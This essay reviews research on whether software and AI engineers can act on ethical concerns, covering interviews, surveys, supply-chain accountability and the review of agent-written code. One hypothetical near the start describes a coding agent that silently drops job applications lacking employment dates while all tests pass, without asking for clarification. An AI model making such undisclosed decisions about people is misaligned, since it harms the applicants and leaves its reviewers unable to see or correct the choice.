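The developers interviewed in 2019 were at least sure that they were answerable for bugs in their code. Engineers now have agents write much of that code. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that accidentally writes a division by zero into an enrolment program. A developer skims the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student can't enrol. Camargo argues that the model is still the one that wrote the faulty line, even after the developer's review, but that who is responsible for the failure is a separate question.

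Most developers would probably accept responsibility in that case, since the mistake is easy to see. Accepting it is harder when the code runs perfectly. Suppose an agent working on the hiring tool drops applications with no employment dates, and all the tests pass. The agent has made a decision about people with irregular careers, and the engineer who approves 2,000 lines of its code may not know there was a decision to make.

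One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that because an agent had created the code, "my understanding of it is very surface level". They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, 2,000 lines take five hours, and rereading them all after each of three rounds of corrections brings the total to 20 hours. The reviewer has to choose between losing the time the agent was supposed to save and being responsible for code she doesn't fully understand. Some participants admitted that they gave their agents unrestricted autonomy and checked less.

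AI code review changes who feels accountable. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers who reviewed each other's work felt that the whole team was responsible for its quality. When a language model did the reviewing, they felt accountable only to their own professional standards. Respondents to a survey reported in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) still wanted human oversight, partly for legal reasons, which means somebody now has to "review the AI review".

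Written surveys cover more people than interviews but lack follow-up questions. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, drew up 35 guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers in 2025. A year later they asked 258 others, at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer, to assess the guidelines. Of those who gave a definite answer, 98% wanted a rule that AI should ask for clarification when context is missing, which the agent in the hiring example failed to do, and 83% wanted to forbid AI to certify its own work.

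These developers disagreed about whether human review can keep up. Some had a second model check the code before a colleague saw it, and one preferred a model from a different family, to make the review less biased. The choice matters because two checkers that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same faults. Another developer thought that people were "not going to be able to keep up" and that teams should focus on writing good automatic tests. Such tests would catch Camargo's division by zero, but they would catch the dropped applications only if someone had thought to test for them.

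Labelling AI-written code was more divisive. Almost everyone (95%) found the guideline relevant, but fewer (81%) wanted to adopt it. Supporters said reviewers need to know which code came from an AI to review it well. One opponent feared that labels would give developers an excuse ("not my fault, AI wrote that!"). Another labels their own contributions instead, on the assumption that AI now writes about 90% of everything.

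Based on Camargo's distinction, a team might satisfy both sides by separately recording which model wrote a piece of code and which person answers for it. But the opponent is worried about behaviour, and people may still blame the model even when a person is named. Naming someone also doesn't address the 20 hours. A developer who has only two hours to read the code under her name is formally accountable for decisions she didn't have time to find.

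## Interviews about authority: why engineers who see a problem often cannot act on it

Even an engineer who has time to find a problem may have no say over whether the company fixes it. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) argue in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* that this is usual in AI development. They analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams, and concluded that the engineers had "ethical awareness without ethical agency", where ethical agency means the practical power to act on an ethical judgement at work. The University of Manchester's announcement of the study, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (September 2026), reports that the engineers readily identified inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many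 also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to.

*Who Governs the Builders?*, which the team presented at a policy conference, used grounded theory, in which researchers label passages in interview transcripts, group the labels into categories, and look for one category that ties the others together. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that their central category applied to every participant, whatever the person's experience, employer or speciality. The method makes such a result likely, because researchers keep adjusting the categories until they fit the interviews. The university's announcement does not give the number of interviewees. The team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

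Vlasceanu and colleagues name five obstacles. Engineers who work deep inside a product are far from the people it affects. Companies use tools and checkboxes to deal with ethical questions. Managers reward speed more than rigour, and commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation. Finally, companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that nobody trained them to make.

Rewarding speed can put engineers who look for problems at a disadvantage. Suppose one engineer on the hiring tool finishes four features in a quarter. Another finishes three and spends the rest of her time discovering that the tool marks down people with career breaks. If the company judges engineers by the number of features they finish, she has had the worse quarter. If she then fixes the problem, no rejected applicant complains, so she has nothing to show her manager for the work.

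Vlasceanu and colleagues call the result "compliance theatre", meaning documents and procedures that signal ethical commitment without changing what the company builds. For the hiring tool, this might be a release form that asks whether the team has considered fairness. An engineer can truthfully tick "yes" because the team discussed it shortly before launch and decided there was no time to address it. An inspector who reads the form won't find out that the tool ranks older applicants too low. The Manchester team therefore wants regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards in practice. This will matter more once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, since they require a lot of documentation.

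Vlasceanu and colleagues also conclude that more ethics training for engineers won't fix the problem. They would rather bring other disciplines into engineering teams than make every engineer an ethicist. Their conclusion is a little too strong, though, because a lack of training is one of the five obstacles. One participant thought that people's concerns were all valid but that "none of them get raised". The remark is evidence that people expect to be overruled or punished if they speak up, but not that they have tried.

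### What to build and how to build it

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, described much of this arrangement six years earlier. They interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities, about who is responsible for the ethics of AI systems. The practitioners accepted some of the responsibility and attributed the rest to almost everyone else involved.

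Many practitioners started with the law. One in the public sector said that organisations first ask whether something is legal, while whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Others relied on their employer's values, though one who described working for "a highly, highly ethical company" couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Clients made the final decision about what to build. After release, the practitioners saw themselves as sharing responsibility with users, and one compared the work to making guns for someone else to fire. They even assigned some responsibility to the machine, which might learn something its makers hadn't intended.

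Orr and Davis attribute this pattern to imbalances of power and knowledge. Clients and executives set a system's aims, often without understanding the technology, and the practitioners who do understand it have no such power. One academic said that somebody is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it".

That leaves engineers with more power than it might seem, because deciding how to build a system involves many choices. The employer is unlikely to ask how the hiring tool handles a CV without dates, or how heavily it weighs one kind of mistake against another. Some interviewees admitted making such choices in a hurry or without much thought. One wanted to improve a system but had only an afternoon to do it. Another said that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences". These people had the authority to decide but lacked time, knowledge or a reason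 to ask.

A vague instruction from management can also cause harm that nobody intended. One private-sector interviewee described data scientists who are told only to maximise profit or clicks, and who do so until the company's advertisements are running on a neo-Nazi site, where the advertisements perform very well. No executive wanted this, but none had given an instruction that ruled it out.

### What engineers tried and what stopped them

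Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did about them. In 2022 they collected 115 survey answers, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They didn't limit the study to AI, but most of the interviewees built "smart" machines of some kind. Only one worked for a big technology company at the time.

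The engineers' concerns look rather different from the published principles. Military uses came up most often (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three respondents raised inequality. One respondent worried about software that sent what people typed into a sign-up form to a marketing platform before they had submitted it. Another had to tell shoppers that a product was nearly sold out when it wasn't, to push them to buy. The respondents selected themselves, so the counts can't show how common each concern is among engineers. But they suggest that studies limited to fairness or transparency will miss engineers who object to a product's purpose.

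What happened next depended a good deal on how much of the business a concern called into question. Widder and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| What the concern was about | Example | What the engineer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in a simulation of crane safety | Reported it | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could cost homeowners their insurance | Proposed a third answer, "maybe", for borderline cases | The client refused, a manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
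| A whole product | Telecoms software whose main use he suspected was surveillance | Reduced his output | He felt powerless because the product was already in use |
| The company's purpose | Payday lending | Saw no way to raise it | He expected the founders to let him leave |

The technical change can be small, as in the insurance case. If the system kept only two decimal places of a degree, rounding could shift a house by up to 1.1 km north or south, possibly across a boundary that decides who gets cover. The engineer, who had once lost many of his own belongings in a flood, wanted the software to return "maybe" for houses near the boundary so that somebody could check them. The client cut him off and said she didn't care.

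Some engineers had more success when they made a practical argument instead of an ethical one. One was worried about a project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture and so lends itself to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too short-staffed for the harder task. Managers could also agree with an ethical concern and still not act on it. When an engineer proposed that an app should track workers only while they were on site, his manager agreed about their privacy but rejected the idea as too much work.

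Direct refusal had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. Others resigned. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Another turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and decided it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

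Interviewees repeatedly cited money as a reason for staying quiet, along with dependants and medical conditions. Immigrants on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and can't find another quickly. One interviewee's director told him that he couldn't fire him, but that the aid sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was more or less over. Hostile managers made it harder to speak up, but so did friendly ones, because people didn't want to upset a boss they liked. Even people who did act could be under severe strain. One interviewee, who quit several jobs over ethical concerns, was once so distressed about what his employer wanted that he threw up in the car park before work.

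The same fears appear in a newer but weaker source, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). It reports a private agency's survey in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared blacklisting and 40% feared losing equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at some AI firms. The question combined serious dangers with ordinary inaccuracy, so the 82% doesn't mean much. The fear about equity is plausible, though, because an engineer whose shares become hers only if she stays another year has a strong reason to avoid conflict until then.

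Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need power to resolve problems more than they need help spotting them. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that engineers need power, but it can't show that they need it more than help spotting problems, because the study recruited people who had already spotted one. This would have left out the Finnish developers of 2019, who counted only physical harm as harm and so would have had nothing to report.

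### Ethics staff without the power to stop a launch

Some companies employ people whose job is to find and raise these problems. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They found that these specialists usually lacked authority too.

Product teams were generally agreeable, but product managers controlled the resources and the timetable. They often consulted the ethics staff just before a launch, when any serious recommendation would cause a delay. The ethics staff therefore had to rely on persuasion. One of them, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, hardly ever mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product".

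Companies also judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethical arguments in the same form. James, an intern, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw any strong enough. Without it, the company carried on as before, so only the side that wanted caution had to prove its case. James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. People who depend on personal relationships to get anything done have to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

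Some engineers caused part of the difficulty by asking for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, when ethics staff introduced them to tools that compare a model's performance across groups. Often there wasn't one. The request is understandable because engineers build to specifications, but a team given an arbitrary pass mark will probably stop thinking about fairness once it reaches it.

The company hadn't decided who could stop a launch, so anyone who tried took a personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer. He left when he realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would effectively have to become a whistleblower, without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made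 headlines.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to Siva, a director at a big technology company, who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards and that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview can't represent directors in general, but this one is useful because it gives a director's own account, while nearly everyone else in this research is talking about people like him.

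*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined which arguments persuade technology companies to change their products. It drew on interviews with 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at such companies within the previous three years. The arguments that worked were that a change would help the company respond to regulation and that it would improve the product's quality. On this account, the companies keep the ethics work that can be justified in one of those two ways.

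An ethics specialist working on the hiring tool could probably get a fix for a fault that garbles two-column CVs, because that is a quality problem. She could also get the documentation that the AI Act requires, although the postponement to December 2027 has made the legal argument for it less urgent. She would have much more trouble with the question of whether an employer should score people on how long they are likely to stay, because the feature may be legal and work as intended. Ahlawat and colleagues think future regulation could help. It would help most if it covered questions like this one as well as documentation.

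### How responsibility moves along a chain of components

Most AI products contain parts that other people built. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about how this affects their sense of responsibility. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, hiding the workings of each so that others can use it without understanding them. Large systems would be hard to build otherwise. But engineers who learn to ignore how other people's modules work may also learn to ignore how their own modules are used.

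A researcher who had developed a general method for optimising machine-learning models thought its applications were endless, and saw no way to abuse it that wouldn't also apply to any other algorithm. One interviewee compared this kind of work to making the equipment that makes pipes, one of which a customer then turns into a gun barrel. He hadn't made the gun, so he didn't know how he could prevent the harm.

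One engineer had assembled a translation demo from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework because it was open source, and he didn't check the translations for bias because people would judge the demo on its speed and accuracy. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. Widder and Nafus noticed that interviewees often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. This engineer, for instance, said that "the data input was taken from official available sources".

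The interviewee closest to the users was a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence clients. He could see how people might misuse his product, and his company vetted its customers. Still, he was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His product also depended on Facebook's hardware and platform, and he distrusted Facebook but could do little about it.

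The people who make the most widely reused parts of AI systems feel the least connection to any particular harm, while those who can see the harm have limited influence over those parts. Each can reasonably argue that someone else is better placed to act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, which poor record-keeping makes worse because an injured person can't trace where the failure happened.

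Relying on others to check for problems is dangerous even when everyone is competent. Suppose the hiring tool passes through five organisations: a laboratory that trains a language model, an open-source group that adapts it to compare texts, a vendor that builds the ranking, a contractor that installs it, and the employer. Each has a 50% chance of finding a bias against older applicants if it looks for one. If all five look, and their chances are independent, the bias gets through about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If each trusts the others and looks only one time in ten, it gets through 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A single organisation that always looked would miss the bias 50% of the time, so it would protect applicants better than five that rarely look.

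A single organisation can't always find the bias alone, although the calculation assumes it can. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the organisation that finally uses a system may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it arises only when the parts interact. For example, the employer's personnel software might delete every job that began more than ten years ago, and the vendor's model might treat a short history as inexperience. Both would be working as documented, but together they would make a person who has held the same job since 2012 look like a beginner.

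Widder and Nafus did their interviews before ChatGPT was released. Engineers now often build on models they can't inspect, so when they say a problem lies upstream, they are more often right, and the claim is harder for anyone to check.

### Why start-ups have it harder

Small companies usually can't afford to train a large model, so they depend on suppliers that barely notice them. A start-up that finds a bias in its supplier's model can complain, add a filter or switch to another supplier whose model it can't inspect either. It may also depend on one client. Contractors and consultants told Widder and colleagues that they had to compromise to keep clients happy, and the pressure to do so seemed to be worst at firms with shaky finances.

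Start-ups also have less time. A three-week fairness test uses up more than a tenth of the time left to a start-up with six months of money. One interviewee said that nearly everyone will choose "doing something uncomfortable" over closing the business. A former employer of his sold user data to advertisers while scrambling for revenue. At companies with many projects, senior engineers could get out of a project by being reassigned, but that option hardly exists at a company with one product.

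An engineer at a start-up does have some advantages. She can speak to the founder directly, and the company may be unable to replace her. One of Widder's interviewees thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else there could write software properly. An engineer can use that leverage to threaten the whole project, but it is less useful for getting three weeks of testing. Vlasceanu and colleagues found the gap between awareness and agency in every type of company. None of these studies measured whether the gap is wider in small companies, so the argument about start-ups rests more on reasoning than on data.

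### Many hands as an excuse

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that a company can spread responsibility over so many roles, teams and levels that nobody can identify one person who must answer for a harm. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that making AI researchers more aware that their work ends up in military or surveillance systems achieves little, because they often have no institutional means of influencing who uses it.

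Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 developers about the ethics of their job for *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023). The same three took a harder line in *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which argues that developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that the market has let them be "unthinking" about their own responsibilities while they build "thinking machines". The paper calls this morally unjustifiable. It draws on the philosopher Arthur Isak Applbaum, who argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that taking on a professional role doesn't ordinarily give a person permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. If he is right, developers, like lawyers, can't settle whether they acted wrongly just by pointing to their role.

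The article also treats the problem of many hands as something developers can hide behind. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, a news summary of the article, adds that a surgeon or a pilot is physically close to the people who depend on her, which reminds her of her duty to them. Developers rarely meet the people their systems affect, and they work without many of the checks that keep other professionals attentive.

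When many people work on a system, it is difficult for an outsider to say who is responsible, and perhaps no one person is responsible for everything. But that doesn't clear any particular person of all responsibility. The translation engineer chose his components, could have tested them, and decided to leave the testing to the next person. Similarly, *What's my role?* (2024) notes that people can excuse themselves from responsibility for the bugs in a machine-learning system on the grounds that such systems will always have some.

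The argument is weaker against engineers who tried to act. The insurance engineer understood the harm, designed a remedy, presented it to the client, and effectively lost his job over it. It would be absurd to call his account of powerlessness an excuse. Griffin and her co-authors don't blame only individuals either, since they hold the market responsible for developers' working conditions. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview about her doctoral thesis, Griffin asks people to treat developers as professionals who make moral decisions with their code. The Manchester team could accept that. The remaining disagreement is over whether a lack of power cancels an engineer's duty or only changes what that duty is.

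Interviews are a poor way to find out how many engineers are making excuses, because engineers have an obvious reason to blame their employers. Few managers besides Siva get to reply, and some may have turned down a proposal for good reasons that the engineer didn't know or has since forgotten. A manager might remember the insurance engineer as someone who embarrassed the firm in front of a client over a problem that affected a handful of houses.

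But engineers also made unflattering admissions that they had little reason to invent, such as pretending to finish tasks, making trade-offs naively and looking away from customers. Outsiders report similar frustrations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Auditors have their own reasons to think their advice was good, but they aren't excusing code they wrote.

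### What an engineer with little power still owes

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the law should divide responsibility among companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The same four factors work fairly well for individuals. Suppose an engineer on the hiring tool notices, two weeks before launch, that applicants over 50 almost never reach the top five. She trained the model, so she contributed a good deal to the problem, and she may be the only person who knows about it. She doesn't control the launch date, but she can still make it more likely, in several ways, that somebody prevents the harm.

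The engineer can count the shortlisted applicants by age in an afternoon, then take ten minutes to send her manager the result, with the number in the first line. She can record the weakness in the documentation that goes to the employer, which matters in a long chain because the next team can't allow for a problem it doesn't know about. She can also decline to tick a box that says the team has dealt with fairness. None of this requires authority over the product. An engineer who does none of it can't fairly blame the result on her lack of power, though she may have been afraid, which excuses her more if the threat was real.

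If her manager reads the message and launches anyway, her duty depends more on how bad the harm is and what she would lose by taking further action. The hospital engineer risked his job over patients' lives. It would be unreasonable to expect the same over a misleading notice about stock, or from someone whose family would have to leave the country within weeks. A rule that every engineer must resign in such cases would do the most harm to the people with the least security. It also wouldn't apply to a director like Siva, who never had a concern in the first place. He could have asked for the figures by age at no risk to himself, so his duty was greater than hers.

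Several of Widder's respondents tried secretly doing the work badly. That may be harmless when the task is to get spam past a filter, but it is harder to defend in the hiring tool, where deliberately poor code could reject people at random and leave managers believing that their engineers had no objection. If someone else would do the work anyway, an engineer has some reason not to resign, because resigning may achieve nothing. But that doesn't justify keeping quiet, because a written warning would help the replacement.

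Engineers can also have a collective duty that none of them has individually. One interviewee told Widder and colleagues that leaders might ignore one person's ultimatum but couldn't risk losing a large part of the staff. Very few other interviewees mentioned unions or other collective action. An engineer who can't stop a launch can at least ask whether her colleagues have noticed the same problem, which is a modest version of the shared responsibility that the Nordic engineers asked for in 2020.

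Employers, however, control most of what engineers risk by speaking up. Thompson's remedies for the problem of many hands were organisational. He proposed adding bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. In the hiring company, this would mean that the person whose bonus depends on the launch date doesn't approve the fairness test. Simpler rules can also help. One of Widder's respondents worked at a company where nobody had to work on software for military use, so an engineer could refuse such a project even without savings, seniority or another job to go to.

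## Surveys and reviews: how common the concerns are and what has changed since 2019

Two of the larger surveys on how common these problems are cover software developers in general, including many who don't build AI. Surveys limited to AI specialists are more relevant to this field but tend to be smaller. The results also depend a good deal on how the questions are worded, because many people who would never say they had built something harmful will agree that their employer's software has an ethical issue.

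### Developers who see a problem in their employer's software

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, whom they recruited in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over a third were software developers, and the others included data scientists, testers and project managers. When asked how they would describe the presence of ethical issues in their employer's software, 123 people (57%) reported at least some issues, including 18 who said there were several. Another 88 reported none, and six didn't know.

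The survey defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society. That covers everything from text that is hard to read to the secret sale of health data. Even so, 88 people reported no concerns. When respondents described the issues in their own words, privacy came up most often, in 42 of 164 coded answers. Some respondents said their companies encouraged teams to collect more data than users knew about. Accessibility for disabled people (19) and accountability (18) came next, followed by transparency (14).

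In response to a narrower question, 68 of 181 people (38%) said their employer had at some point asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The other 36 people in the sample did not answer, and some may have skipped the question because they were bound by confidentiality agreements. The share for the whole sample would be between 31%, if none of the 36 had received such a request, and 48%, if all of them had.

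The people who had reported ethical issues were more hopeful about their influence than the interviewed engineers who felt powerless. Of 123 respondents, 75 felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues. Only 30 of 121 said they could rarely or never intervene, and 31 of 116 said that telling senior colleagues their views rarely or never changed the product.

The survey and the interviews may differ because they cover different kinds of problem. For example, someone who once improved the colour contrast on a web page could truthfully tell Olson's team that she was able to intervene. Widder and colleagues, who recruited people with ethical concerns, found that engineers could get a bug fixed but had much less say over a product's purpose.

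The survey supports the complaint that managers reward speed. Just over half of the respondents (103 of 180) said their teams put quality first when developing new features. Of the 22 who said release deadlines came first, 14 thought this got in the way of ethics, as did 14 of the 25 who said investors' expectations came first. These groups are small, but their answers fit what engineers told the Manchester researchers.

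Olson and colleagues also found that women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their employers valued their ethical opinions. This seems to contradict the interviews in which ethics staff thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. The difference is probably due to the sample, because in the second round the researchers deliberately recruited more women, people of colour and people from the Global South (loosely, the world's poorer countries). The two largest groups were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, each about 28% of respondents.

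With a sample like this, an apparent difference between women and men may be a difference between South Africa and Western Europe. The researchers measured how closely the characteristics were related, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other), and got more than 0.8 for race, nationality and country of residence. They suggest that Ubuntu, an African philosophy of communal responsibility, makes South African workplaces more open to ethical concerns. That is possible, but the survey had no questions about Ubuntu, and differences in industry or job level could produce the same pattern.

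The mix of respondents also affects the main result. Suppose 65% of practitioners in the Global South and 50% of those elsewhere would report an issue. A sample split equally between the two groups would give 57.5%, while one with 10% from the Global South would give 51.5%. The 57% figure therefore shows that such concerns are common among quite varied people, but it isn't an estimate for the world's developers.

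### Regret and compliance in Silicon Valley

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area. The research firm RIWI ran the survey by smartphone in mid-2024. About 78% of the respondents were men, and 60% worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. They worked on all kinds of software.

Over half (the paper doesn't give the exact percentage) said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The question probably missed some of the strongest cases, since an engineer who regretted a project enough to resign would now be at a different company. But a person can regret one feature and still think well of the product. Only 11% of the developers at large firms believed their product was doing society more harm than good.

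Miklian and Hoelscher then asked what respondents would do if they felt pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that someone could use for surveillance. Of those who answered, 74% said they would still build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The trade publication IT Brew, covering the paper after it appeared online in January 2026, took this to mean that most engineers would "turn a blind eye".

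The answers don't fully support that. Over half of the social media employees chose the reply that they would build the feature "without significant objection", so the 74% may include people who would object first and then comply. The example is also ambiguous, because an ordinary login record is a security feature that someone could use for surveillance. A developer might reasonably agree to build it and ask for limits on who can read it. Still, people tend to make themselves look good in surveys, and refusing is the more flattering answer. The share who would comply with a clearly harmful order could therefore be lower or higher than 74%.

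The question was hypothetical, and Miklian and Hoelscher don't report how many respondents had faced such pressure. They conclude that many developers have felt pressure to act against their values, based partly on the fact that about 80% agreed that software developers face ethical issues in their work. But a developer can agree with that without having faced an ethical issue herself. The 38% in Olson's survey is better evidence because it is based on requests that people remembered receiving.

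At start-ups (companies with fewer than 50 employees), 38% of the developers surveyed thought their product was having a net negative effect on society. Start-up employees made up 15% of the sample, so this is only about 24 people. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that small companies may work on riskier ideas or have fewer resources to reduce harm, and that employees of large firms may be more careful about admitting harm. The last explanation is quite plausible because people answered the survey on their phones, possibly at work.

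Eighty-one percent of developers said the personal values of their chief executive or founder influenced their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Developers at companies of every size held this view. It fits the interviews in which engineers could decide how to build something but had little influence over what to build.

### What AI specialists put first

The surveys of AI specialists focus more on which principles people consider important. Pant and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 AI practitioners, and Khan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared principles this way, including these two and Olson's. Privacy came first in all four, probably because privacy law is older and stricter than most law on AI.

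The surveys' results differ on much of the rest. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in Khan's survey but below reliability, safety and accountability in Pant's. Some of this is probably due to who took part, since a lawmaker may think first of discrimination and an engineer who has been looking for a fault may think of reliability. The surveys also asked different questions. Olson and colleagues asked which problems respondents' software had, and a team that takes privacy seriously may have fewer privacy problems to report.

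In the fourth survey, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) asked the same questions of AI practitioners, a representative sample of the American public, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. As Deng and colleagues summarise the results, the public gave more weight than practitioners to transparency, accountability and privacy. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public and the crowdworkers were more inclined to put safety and privacy first. According to Olson and colleagues, practitioners in the study valued responsible AI less overall than the public did, and women and Black respondents valued it more than other respondents.

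This matters when engineers have to choose between principles without asking the people affected. An engineer who puts fairness first may think it is an obvious improvement to record applicants' race so the team can test for bias, but an applicant who cares more about privacy may not want a prospective employer to have that information. Both have good reasons, and a team of only engineers might not realise that anyone would object.

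In a more recent book chapter, *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) combined earlier studies with new data and also found that AI developers' values and ideology differ significantly from the public's. This difference weakens the common assumption that a conscientious engineer can stand in for the user. It doesn't make the engineers wrong, since they may know something about the risks that the public doesn't.

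A survey can measure only the concerns it includes. Lists of standard AI principles have no obvious place for military work, the most frequent concern in Widder's survey. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, used a very different list. Students rated their concern about their work being used for military purposes, by an exploitative employer, or in ways that damage the environment, privacy or other people's mental health. The list did not include fairness, a focus of much AI research.

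Other researchers could copy two features of the student survey. The invitation described its purpose as helping computer science teachers, so that students with strong views on ethics would not be the only ones to respond. Students also said what they thought most job-seeking graduates believed. People are often more candid about their peers than about themselves, and a student who wrongly thinks that no one else cares may be less willing to turn down a job.

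| Survey | Who answered | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 217 practitioners, about a third of them living in Africa | Software in general |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the Bay Area | Software in general |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners | AI |
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers | AI |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Practitioners, the American public and crowdworkers | AI |
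| *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* | Students in Canada and the United States | Computing in general |

### How 161 studies describe the change

None of these surveys tracked the same people over time, so the best source on changes since 2019 is the review by Deng and colleagues. They looked for peer-reviewed studies in which researchers had questioned or observed practitioners in industry, and excluded those that covered only academics or public-sector developers. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They read the resulting 161 papers without help from generative AI and sorted them by theme.

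Only two of the papers date from 2019 and 11 from 2020, compared with 49 from 2024, so there is much less evidence about the starting point than about recent years. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They report growing use of software toolkits for fairness testing, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, and one of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the company's technical report on Fairlearn. These ties are a reason for some caution about the review's positive findings, but less about its negative ones, which are unflattering to companies like Microsoft.

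Awareness has grown. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues at all. The Finnish developers who worried only about physical harm are an example. In more recent studies, practitioners generally know about these issues and can explain why they matter, even if dealing with them is someone else's job. In Marie Oldfield's 2024 survey, for example, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than researchers had found in 2019, although the two samples were different.

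Some of this growth may come from changes in whom researchers interview. Suppose 20% of ordinary engineers and 90% of ethics specialists are aware of a problem, and neither figure changes. A 2019 study of 18 engineers and two specialists would find that 27% of its participants were aware. By 2024 companies employ more specialists, so a new study might include ten of each and find 55%, about double the earlier figure.

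Repeat interviews with the same people avoid this problem. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. She studied moral ambivalence, meaning that developers often have reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. Deng and colleagues say that she spoke to the same 26 practitioners both times. Vaast counts 55 interviews in the first round and 43 in the second, so the 26 may be the people who took part in both.

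According to the review, the 26 saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, whatever their own experience of such work. This is probably the best evidence for growing awareness, since a change in who was asked can't explain their answers. But people who were still working in AI and willing to talk again after three years may have been unusually interested in the subject. They were also three years further into their careers, and by 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a topic of everyday conversation. They may have been reporting what they heard around them more than any change in how they worked.

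Awareness also grew for different reasons in different places. Practitioners in the European Union often said they had learned about these issues through data-protection law, while those in the United States and Britain more often mentioned company policies and public debate. German practitioners described the influence of their country's tradition of works councils, which long predates AI and gives employees a formal say in how a company is run. The Nordic engineers who wanted unions to play a larger role were asking for something similar.

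### More tools and specialists, but still a low priority

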